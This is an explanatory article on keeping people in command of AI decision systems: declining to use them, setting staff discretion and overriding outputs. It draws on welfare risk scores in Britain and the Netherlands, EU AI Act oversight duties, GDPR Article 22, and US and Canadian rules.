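# Declining to use AI, setting human discretion and keeping the power to override

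## What does it mean for people to stay in command of an AI system?

Human-in-command means that people decide whether, when and how to use an AI system, and can override it. The term comes from European policy and covers three powers. People can decline to use a system, for one case or altogether (non-use). They can set how much staff may use their own judgment while it runs (discretion). They can also replace, reverse or ignore its output in a particular case (override). The question of who should hold these powers arises in courts, hospitals and welfare offices, and the British benefits system is an ordinary, fairly well-documented example.

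### A welfare office with a risk score

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, and estimates that fraud and error accounted for between nothing and £60 million of that. The department has used a machine-learning model to flag suspect requests since May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The model learned from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent.

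DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the next steps. A request with a high score goes to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the request before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. DWP also mixes in requests from a random control group, so a referral alone proves little. Staff rejected about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, saving less than £5 million, according to a letter from the department's top official to MPs reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The median delay for flagged claimants whom staff approve is one day.

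In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department stated that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. The advances model triggers a check before payment, which is milder than a fraud referral but can still require a person short of money to find more documents.

The department, rather than the caseworker, decides whether to use the model. Before the model, DWP made every claimant attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. In its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which has the same title as the record, DWP ruled out doing nothing about fraud and rejected a return to checking everyone as inefficient and a burden on honest claimants. The assessment also found that the model flagged some older age groups more often than claimants aged 35 to 44, although those flags were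 less often correct. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep it running meanwhile, though another department might have switched it off.

Employees have plenty of discretion over flagged requests, since they have no score to follow and can consider all the evidence, but there may be no employee involved in an unflagged request. DWP says the model does no automated decision-making, yet it compares payment times against requests "approved automatically". Its assurance therefore holds for refusals, but a low score lets a payment go ahead without human review unless some other fraud control catches it.

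When an employee approves a flagged request, the flag no longer has any effect, so the employee has overridden the model without knowing it. Hiding the score keeps it from influencing the employee's judgment, but it also prevents the employee, who is best placed to notice a run of bad flags, from recognising them as the model's. The department's statisticians look for bad flags instead, by comparing the flagged requests with the control group.

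### The 2019 definition and the three "loops"

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, defines human-in-command as the capability to oversee the overall activity of an AI system, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide whether, when and how to use the system in each situation. This "can include" deciding not to use the system in a particular situation, establishing levels of human discretion during use, or ensuring the ability to override a decision. The European Commission, which had set up the group to draft ethical guidance, repeated the definition the same day in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a communication to the other EU institutions.

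The words "can include" and "or" make the three powers examples, so an organisation could keep only one of them and still claim to be in command. The definition also refers to non-use in a particular situation, which leaves open who decides whether to have the system in the first place. An earlier version was broader on this point. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, took up the subject in *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). In the EESC's press release, the rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, wanted people in command of "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including whether society wants machines to do certain jobs at all.

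The Expert Group listed human-in-command with two other arrangements. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person intervenes in every decision cycle, which the group thought was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. In a human-on-the-loop system, people can intervene during design and monitor the system once it runs. Other writers use this second term slightly differently, to mean that a supervisor watches a running system and steps in only when necessary. The group's guidelines tied the amount of oversight to the stakes, so a system that recommends books needs less than one that diagnoses cancer. The Commission added that a system needs more testing and stricter governance when people can have less oversight of it. The guidelines were not binding, but the EU AI Act later made human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

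Both loop terms describe a person's relation to a system that is already running. Command is the authority to decide whether it runs and on what terms. The DWP employee who decides on a flagged advance is in the loop but not in command. The head of the department's risk and intelligence service, whom DWP names as the model's responsible owner, has a share in command but may never handle a case.

Being in the loop can itself mean very different things. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, borrow a device from computability theory to tell the cases apart. They treat the automated process as a machine that can stop at certain points and consult an "oracle", and the oracle is the person. A consultation counts as a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The power to halt the machine with no output does not count.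 Three setups follow:

- With no real queries, the person can let the process finish or stop it, and that is all. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring.
- With exactly one real query, at the end, the person's answer is the output (endpoint action).
- With more than one, and perhaps no fixed limit, person and machine pass the work back and forth (involved interaction).

Their example is a route planner in a car. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver, starting with where and when to travel. A driver who is offered only one route can reject it but has no way to get a better one. Under this scheme, a flagged advance is an endpoint action because the employee's answer settles the request, while an unflagged advance that passes every other control involves no query. The same system can therefore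 fall into two categories, depending on the score. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety and human agency, but they also find that the more human and machine contributions mix, the harder it becomes to say who was responsible for the result.

### Decision support and automated decisions

In decision support, a system advises a person who formally makes the decision. In an automated decision, the system's output takes effect without anyone deciding the case. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without enough checking or to overlook problems the system misses, can blur this distinction. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to an automated one, even if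 a person formally makes the decision. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS concludes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should oversee the system as if it were operating on its own.

The label "decision support" is weaker evidence that a person makes the decision than it sounds, because it only establishes who signs it. To learn whether the signatory actually decides, one would need to know how often they depart from the system's advice and whether those departures are related to the facts of the case.

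### Who holds which power, and when

Four parties can hold some of these powers. The provider develops and supplies the system, the deployer uses it in its own work, the operator handles the outputs, and the affected person is the one the decision concerns. What each can do depends a good deal on timing.

| Holder | Before adoption | While a case is open | After a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Can refuse to supply the system for a purpose; designs whether it can explain, pause or hand over a case | Usually absent | Can change or withdraw the product |
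| Deployer | Decides whether to use it and for which cases; sets the rules for staff | Can suspend it, or take a class of cases away from it | Can reverse decisions, order retraining or end use |
| Operator | Rarely has a say | Accepts or overrides the output, within the deployer's rules | Can sometimes reopen a case |
| Affected person | Rarely has a say | Can supply evidence | Can appeal, and sometimes demand that a person look again |

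The same organisation can be both provider and deployer. DWP lists no outside supplier for the advances model, so it fills both roles. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, found that Rotterdam built its welfare model with help from the consultancy Accenture.

Two Dutch cities show how differently a welfare office can divide the same powers. Rotterdam used its model from 2017 until it paused it in 2021. The model gave every benefit recipient a score between 0 and 1, and the city invited those with the highest scores to an interview, on average about a thousand people, with exceptions for cases such as a recent investigation. An income consultant then looked into each case and decided whether the benefit was lawful. In its public entry on the model, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the Municipality of Rotterdam emphasizes the consultant's role and says the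 algorithm only chose whom to invite. That is true, but it means the consultant's power over the outcome began only after the model's scores had led the city to summon people, which was what they disliked.

In a pilot from April to July 2023, Amsterdam used a model called Smart Check to label every application for social assistance as worth investigating or not. According to the municipality's *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application really deserved an investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and gave an opinion, and a third, from the income department, made the decision. Income staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation on their own initiative, so staff could override the model in either direction. Amsterdam took the opposite approach to DWP on automation bias, showing staff which data had led to a label and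 relying on training and written instructions to keep them from trusting it too much. None of these employees could decide whether the city would keep using Smart Check.

A formal power to override an AI system may also be of little use to the person who holds it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The deployer could thus nullify the operator's power to override by restricting the operator's discretion, without changing the software.

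Affected people are usually the last to get a say. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal, as with any other payment decision, and can apply again, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model. An appeal also covers only a refusal, so it doesn't help someone whom the model flagged and an employee then approved a day late. PS News (2023) reported that, in Rotterdam, external auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. That makes it hard for them to contest being selected. EU data protection law gives people the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the result, but the European Commission describes these as rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, so a single official at the end of the process may be enough to take a case outside them.

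The question of whether to use AI at all also arises again with every new purpose. In July 2025 the advances model was the only machine-learning model that DWP had in live service at scale. By November 2026 the department was testing another to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). That assurance gives staff authority over the outcome of each review, but no say in whether a model should choose the claims.

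### Rules, discretion and the front line

Discussions of why officials should have discretion usually start with the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who studied the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to particular people. He called them street-level bureaucrats. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) summarizes the conflict Lipsky saw in their work. They must treat everyone alike, which requires rules fixed in advance, but they must also respond to each person's circumstances, which requires judgment. Lipsky called this an "essential paradox" because more of one necessarily means less of the other.

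There are serious arguments for both rules and discretion. Discretion lets the prejudices and moods of unelected officials affect decisions, and two claimants with the same facts may get different answers from different officials. But policies have vague and conflicting goals, and no rule-writer foresees every situation. Two people might ask for an advance with identical entries on the form, though one of them has no papers because she left a violent partner the night before. A rule based only on the form would treat them the same, while an official who talks to them could take her situation into account. Green, citing another political scientist, James Q. Wilson, notes that there is no "objective" solution to how a public office should balance rules and discretion.

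A risk model works like a rule in that it gives the same score to the same inputs and cannot examine an unusual case differently. This consistency is a large part of its appeal. Before piloting its Smart Check model, the Municipality of Amsterdam reported that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all the sensitive characteristics the city had tested, such as age and nationality. The city was analysing a system it hoped to use, but it was right to compare the model with its staff, because officials may be biased too.

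An office can set a different balance between rules and discretion at each stage of a process. DWP uses a rule, applied by a model, to select requests for a closer look, and leaves the outcome to an employee's judgment. Only the employee can refuse a request, but they cannot single out claimants who seem suspicious. This division works well only if the model selects the right requests, and the department's own finding about older claimants counts against the model. An employee's careful judgment can prevent a wrong refusal, but the claimant will still have had the lost time and trouble of a check they should not have faced.

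Front-line staff also decide for themselves how much weight to give an AI system's output. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about whether to intervene in a family. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied heavily on past records and did not account for context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. They had settled among themselves when to take the scores into account, without needing a manager to set their level of discretion, and they showed no principled resistance to the tool.

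## What does the law require?

The European Union made part of the 2019 definition binding in its 2024 AI Act. Article 14, on human oversight, applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including policing, migration, employment, education and public benefits. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers and deployers have to meet extra requirements.

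### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The current wording is in *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The purpose, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a screen that shows a caseworker the facts behind a score, and could identify a rule for the deployer to carry out, such as having a colleague check every refusal.

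Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system advises people who make the decisions;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
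- (e) intervene while the system is running, or stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Point (d) takes two of the three powers of human-in-command, non-use and override, almost directly from the 2019 guidelines, but it omits the power to set levels of discretion. The paragraph requires the provider to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that some of them make little sense for its product.

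Article 14 requires that people be able to decline to use a system, but it contains no rule about when they should. It sets no error rate, degree of uncertainty or type of case that would oblige an operator to disregard the output. If staff in one benefits office reject a fifth of the system's flags and staff in another have never rejected one, both offices could be complying, provided that the staff in each were really able to reject flags.

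There is a decent argument for leaving this open, because Article 14 covers exam marking, border checks and water supply, and a threshold that suited one would probably be wrong for the others. But an operator who declines has no legal standard to cite if a manager objects, and an operator who accepts everything breaks no rule in the article. Oversight is also hard for regulators to check. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that the ability to override does not show in the output. An inspector can see that the deployer assigned and trained someone, but that is poor evidence that the person would step in when it mattered.

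The override in point (d) changes one result, whereas the stop procedure in point (e) affects every case the system is handling. If a provider offered only a stop button, the operator could only let the process finish or end it, which Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. The safe-state requirement matters because stopping can itself cause harm. If a system controls the pressure in a water network, for example, engineers need to know what the pumps and valves will do once it stops.

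Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which compares people's faces, gait or similar features with a database to recognise them, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each verify and confirm it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as an airport gate comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo.

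The two-person rule has a wide exception, under which EU or national law can set it aside as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception affects some of the people who most need the second check. It removes only the double verification, and the five abilities in paragraph 4 are still required.

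### What deployers must add

Article 14 is mainly about design, but good design doesn't help an operator much if their manager forbids overrides. Article 26 covers the deployer's duties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces its opening paragraphs in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", along with the support they need.

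Authority is the most important of these. An employer who discouraged or forbade overrides of a high-risk system, as some managers did in the Polish job centres, would find it hard to argue that its staff had the necessary authority. The Act is less helpful against an employer who permits overrides but allows only two minutes for each case. "Support" might be read to include enough time, but Article 26 sets no minimum. Its third paragraph also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so in practice the deployer still decides how much discretion staff have.

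Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national regulator. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) lists this among the main duties. The duty concerns the system as a whole, so it doesn't cover what a caseworker should do with one doubtful score. A 2025 US memorandum, M-25-21, similarly requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that falls short of the memorandum's minimum practices.

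Paragraph 8 of the European Commission's *Article 26* also requires public authorities to check that a high-risk system is in the EU's database before they use it, and bars them from using it if it isn't. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, but this duty doesn't give them a right to refuse it. Elsewhere, the Act bans some uses regardless of human oversight, such as inferring the emotions of employees or pupils for anything other than medical or safety reasons.

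### The dates

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as those that assess benefit claims or job applicants;
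- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Machinery follows a separate route, under which the Commission has until August 2028 to write the requirements into the machinery rules.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to work out for itself what "effectively overseen" means for its product. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

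Older systems may be exempt for longer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider that lawfully put a type and model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without the new obligations until it significantly changes the design. For systems that public authorities use, the 2024 text set a final deadline of August 2030. A city that buys a fraud-detection model in 2027 could therefore run it for some time before Article 14 applies.

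### A reviewer who cannot change the outcome

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid these duties by putting a person at the end of the process and calling the system decision support. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The draft treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

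One of its examples closely resembles the British advances model. A system flags benefit applications that show signs of fraud, and a human case handler decides whether each flagged claim is fraudulent. The Commission counts the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. DWP is outside the EU, but a Dutch or Spanish office with the same arrangement would have to comply.

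Bauer reads the draft as saying only that a reviewer who cannot in fact overturn the output doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft's general rule is that even a reviewer with full power to overturn the output makes no difference to whether a use falls within Annex III.

Human review matters for some exemptions. The Act lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The draft would exempt a chatbot that looks up an applicant's age for a case handler who has to check the information, but not one that answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies. For the exemption on past decisions, any review that changes the earlier assessment has to be "proper", which the Commission takes to mean meaningful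 and comprehensive. Someone without the power to change anything probably could not carry out such a review. The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people by evaluating or predicting things like their reliability or behaviour, which excludes most risk scores.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a human reviewer who can't override the system doesn't help the provider avoid a high-risk classification. Once the system is classified as high-risk, having such a reviewer is itself a problem, because Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing the system be able to override it, and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to do so. The Commission could still change the examples in the guidelines.

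### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

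Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that organisations cannot avoid the rule just by having an official sign each decision. In their view, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the banks, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

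The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not then get an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

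Having a loan officer at the end of the process is therefore not enough to keep the score outside Article 22. The Court did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score, which leaves room for argument about lenders who occasionally depart from it. But the ruling gives legal weight to how often staff decide against the system, which organisations often do not record.

Article 22 had not changed by the summer of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. After the AI changes took effect in July, White & Case reported that the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully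 involved in it.

### A gate or a switch

Articles 14 and 22 both call for human involvement, but of different kinds. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision is made, the person is a necessary part of the process and their role is *constitutive*. If the decision goes ahead anyway but the person could have stopped or changed it, their role is *corrective*.

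Levels 5 and 6 on a well-known scale of automation illustrate the test. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. If the operator has left the desk, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6, even though the levels are only one step apart on the scale.

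On the usual reading, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a human to take part in each decision. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires a supervisor with the training and opportunity to intervene, and that this may protect people better. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case is a necessary part of the process even if they never read the file, but a supervisor who can intervene may catch more errors, even though they aren't needed for each decision. This contrast rests on the wording of Article 22. *SCHUFA* and the 2018 guidelines have narrowed the difference between the two articles, since token human involvement no longer reliably satisfies the GDPR either.

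A person in a corrective role can intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions and adjust the system, or set limits before the system runs. Only the first can change the outcome for the person the decision concerns. At DWP, the employee who decides on a flagged advance intervenes before the decision takes effect. The department's statisticians correct the system afterwards, which may help next year's claimants but not someone who has already waited an extra day.

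Article 14 doesn't fit the scheme perfectly. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, as such, is never a necessary link in the decision, but the two-person check on biometric matches plainly is one. The warning about automation bias also applies especially to systems that advise human decision-makers, who will often be the only people able to oversee the system. Baum and Laux accept that one person can have both roles but think this is risky, because someone whose job is to keep cases moving may lack the distance to question how the system handles them. They suggest that someone else should review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the system should flag cases where the operator and an independent benchmark disagree. For a welfare office, the separate review seems better, since a caseworker sees one file at a time and may never notice that the system is wrong about a whole group.

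### Canada, California and Illinois

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy, not a statute, and it binds federal departments. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. The system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

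This is simpler to apply than Article 14, because a department can at least tell whether a person made the decision. It is also easier to satisfy by just having someone sign off. Green, who surveyed policies that require human oversight, doubts that people can do the job such policies give them. The original 2019 text had another safeguard that Article 14 lacks. Before a department could use a level III system at all, it needed approval from its most senior official, and for level IV it needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

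California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software also may not base a determination solely on data about groups of patients.

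The ban on denying, delaying or modifying care does not mention approvals. Read alone, it would let software approve a request without a clinician, much as a low fraud score at DWP can lead to payment without human review. But another sentence reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, which suggests that approvals need one too. Refusals clearly have to go through a clinician, who must be better qualified than the reviewer Canada's directive guarantees. The law also names the material the clinician has to consider, so an insurer whose doctors signed batches of denials without opening the records would be breaking it. The law does not set a minimum time for each case or limit how many a clinician may handle in a day.

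Illinois has taken the decision to use AI to provide therapy away from deployers. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in effect since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administration, such as scheduling and billing, and for support work, such as preparing notes. For support work, they need the client's written consent if the software records or transcribes the session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

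The ban covers only particular tasks, so therapists can use AI for the rest of their work. The law also exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so whether the ban applies to a chatbot may depend largely on how the company describes it. Therapists have no discretion over the banned tasks. A therapist who believes a chatbot would help a particular client through the nights between sessions cannot use it that way, even if the client agrees and the therapist reads every exchange the next morning. Under the EU Act, a deployer could decide whether to use the chatbot in such a case, but in Illinois only the legislature could allow it.

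## On what grounds should an organisation decline to use a system?

EU law bans a few uses of AI. Otherwise, it requires that people be able to decline a system but leaves the reasons to them. An organisation might decline for any of five reasons. The system may not work for the people or conditions it will be used for. Its errors may be serious and irreversible. Its purpose may be illegitimate, even if the system is accurate. The decision may call for reasons or individual judgment that the system cannot supply. The organisation may have nothing to fall back on if the system fails. Better performance can remove the first two objections but does much less to address the other three.

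### Objections that better performance would remove

In 2017 Epic, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random patient who develops the condition than to a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals adopted the tool before a 2021 study measured its AUC at 0.63. Epic then stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version. A hospital could have found the problem earlier by testing the tool on its own past patients.

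A system trained on a lot of data can still be a poor fit for some places. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use when deciding whether to detain defendants before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its risk thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Those places have a reason to decline the tool, or at least to recalibrate it, that other places may not have. Makers of automated vehicles already set limits on where their systems should be used, which they call an operational design domain.

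Irreversible errors call for a higher standard. The proposed LYFT score would have allocated donor kidneys by predicting how many years each patient would gain from a transplant. Its AUC was 0.68, which Wang and colleagues take to mean that it would rank two patients in the wrong order 32% of the time. Surgeons can't move a transplanted kidney to the other patient. The low accuracy was one reason the proposal failed. But any way of allocating kidneys involves irreversible choices, so a hospital can't avoid them by declining the score. Irreversibility is a stronger reason to decline when the organisation can wait or use a process whose mistakes it can correct.

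A proposal by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues for hip and knee replacements is less clear-cut. They suggested using predicted mortality to move the riskiest tenth of Medicare patients down the queue. They estimated that this would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would not have died, or nearly four wrong postponements for each futile operation averted. A hospital can still operate on these patients later, but they will have spent extra months in pain.

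### Objections that accuracy does not answer

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether the tool would be just if that disparity had never existed. Detaining people because of their predicted risk means locking them up for something they have not done. Critics say this fails to respect them as responsible agents, and that objection would hold even if the predictions were perfect. Narayanan takes no side on detention but wants people to debate it.

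*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) puts legitimacy, which settles whether a system should have power over people at all, before fairness, which concerns how the system uses that power. An organisation could ask whether it would accept a flawless human official doing the same job. If not, it should decline the system without comparing error rates. A court that considers preventive detention lawful and necessary will easily answer yes, so the test only helps people who are willing to question the purpose.

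Individual judgment is needed partly because systems perform imperfectly. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of suspected child maltreatment in a Pennsylvania county, and a family may score high because of abuse or because it is poor. Money or practical help might solve the second problem, but the model cannot tell the two apart, though a better one might. People also need reasons they can dispute. In the Dutch welfare scandal, the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, often using incorrect data that the parents had no effective way to correct. A system that gave its true reasons and took account of new facts would meet much of this objection. People would still expect a person to answer for the decision, and the US memorandum M-25-21 counts accountability among the sources of risk.

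A more accurate system can make the lack of a fallback worse, because an organisation that trusts it has less reason to keep the staff who used to do the work. If the British advances model failed, DWP could pay the requests that the model would have flagged, since rejecting them saves relatively little. A hospital that had let its radiologists go after buying a system to read scans would have no such option, and it should not have bought the system on those terms.

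### The argument against predictive optimization

Wang and her co-authors Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a more general case for non-use. Their argument has five premises:

1. Predictive optimization is a distinct way of making decisions. It uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and the organisation bases a decision about that person on the prediction.
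2. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. To be legitimate, a system must at least keep those promises, because the public accepted it on the strength of them.
3. Seven flaws, which arise from the ordinary steps of building and using such a system, undermine the promises.
4. Technical fixes cannot remove the flaws without giving up what made the approach attractive. Testing whether a decision helps people, for example, can take an experiment and years of waiting.
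5. All seven flaws appear in all eight prominent systems that the authors examined, so new systems will probably have them too.

They conclude that people should presume such a system illegitimate until its developer or deployer has answered each objection. So far, critics have had to prove harm one system at a time.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction is not intervention | A forecast doesn't show which action would help | Reminders reduce missed court dates, but a risk score only predicts them |
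| Wrong target | The model predicts a measurable stand-in | Optum's ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs in place of medical need |
| Mismatched data | The people in the data differ from those the system will judge | Upstart, a lender, knows about repayment only from people who got loans |
| Limits to prediction | Much of social life is hard to foresee | COMPAS had 137 inputs and did about as well as a formula with two |
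| Unequal errors | Mistakes fall more heavily on some groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often |
| Poor contestability | People can't find or correct mistakes | A glitch distorted some Allegheny scores without families knowing |
| Gaming | People change their behaviour to suit the measure | COMPAS asks defendants whether "a hungry person has a right to steal" |

The flaw of unequal errors can arise mathematically when a tool is equally well calibrated for two populations that reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool sorts defendants into a high-risk group, of whom 60% reoffend, and a low-risk group, of whom 10% do, and that these rates hold for both populations. If half of the first population reoffends, the tool must label 80% of it high-risk, including 64% of the people who do not reoffend. If a fifth of the second population reoffends, the tool must label 20% of it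 high-risk, including 10% of the people who do not reoffend. Perfect prediction would remove this gap in false alarms, so the objection depends on how predictable people are.

The eight systems cover bail (COMPAS), child protection (Allegheny), hiring (HireVue), student dropout (EAB Navigate), lending (Upstart), suicide risk (Facebook), healthcare (ImpactPro) and life insurance (Velogica). The authors reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidates, and chose these eight because they were consequential, widespread, still in use and documented well enough to study. For more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, such as research on a similar system or their own analysis. They attribute many of the gaps to companies' secrecy and a lack of published research. These gaps are a good reason to demand evidence from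 developers, but weaker support for the claim that every new system will fail.

The second premise also seems too strict. A system with a well-staffed appeals office might save no money and still treat people better than before, and it would be odd to call it illegitimate because it was less efficient than promised. The fourth premise is safer but narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues object to one way of using data, and an organisation can often choose another. They recommend simpler models and proper tests of what an intervention achieves. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they dropped "presumptively illegitimate" and wrote that the approach fails on its own terms.

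The presumption can be overcome, and the authors would require less justification from a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday than from a court. They would require the most for systems used by public bodies, for decisions that people cannot avoid by going elsewhere, and for systems that impose burdens such as detention. Read strictly, their definition excludes DWP's advances model, because the model estimates whether a request already made is fraudulent, though most of the flaws could still affect it.

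They also suggest that an organisation could instead draw lots among qualified applicants for a scarce place, or use broad categories that the public can understand and dispute. In the early COVID-19 vaccine rollout, American authorities gave priority to older people because of their risk, and to healthcare workers partly in recognition of the danger they had faced. A model that ranked everyone by risk of death would have left out the second reason, and few people could have planned around their place in the ranking.

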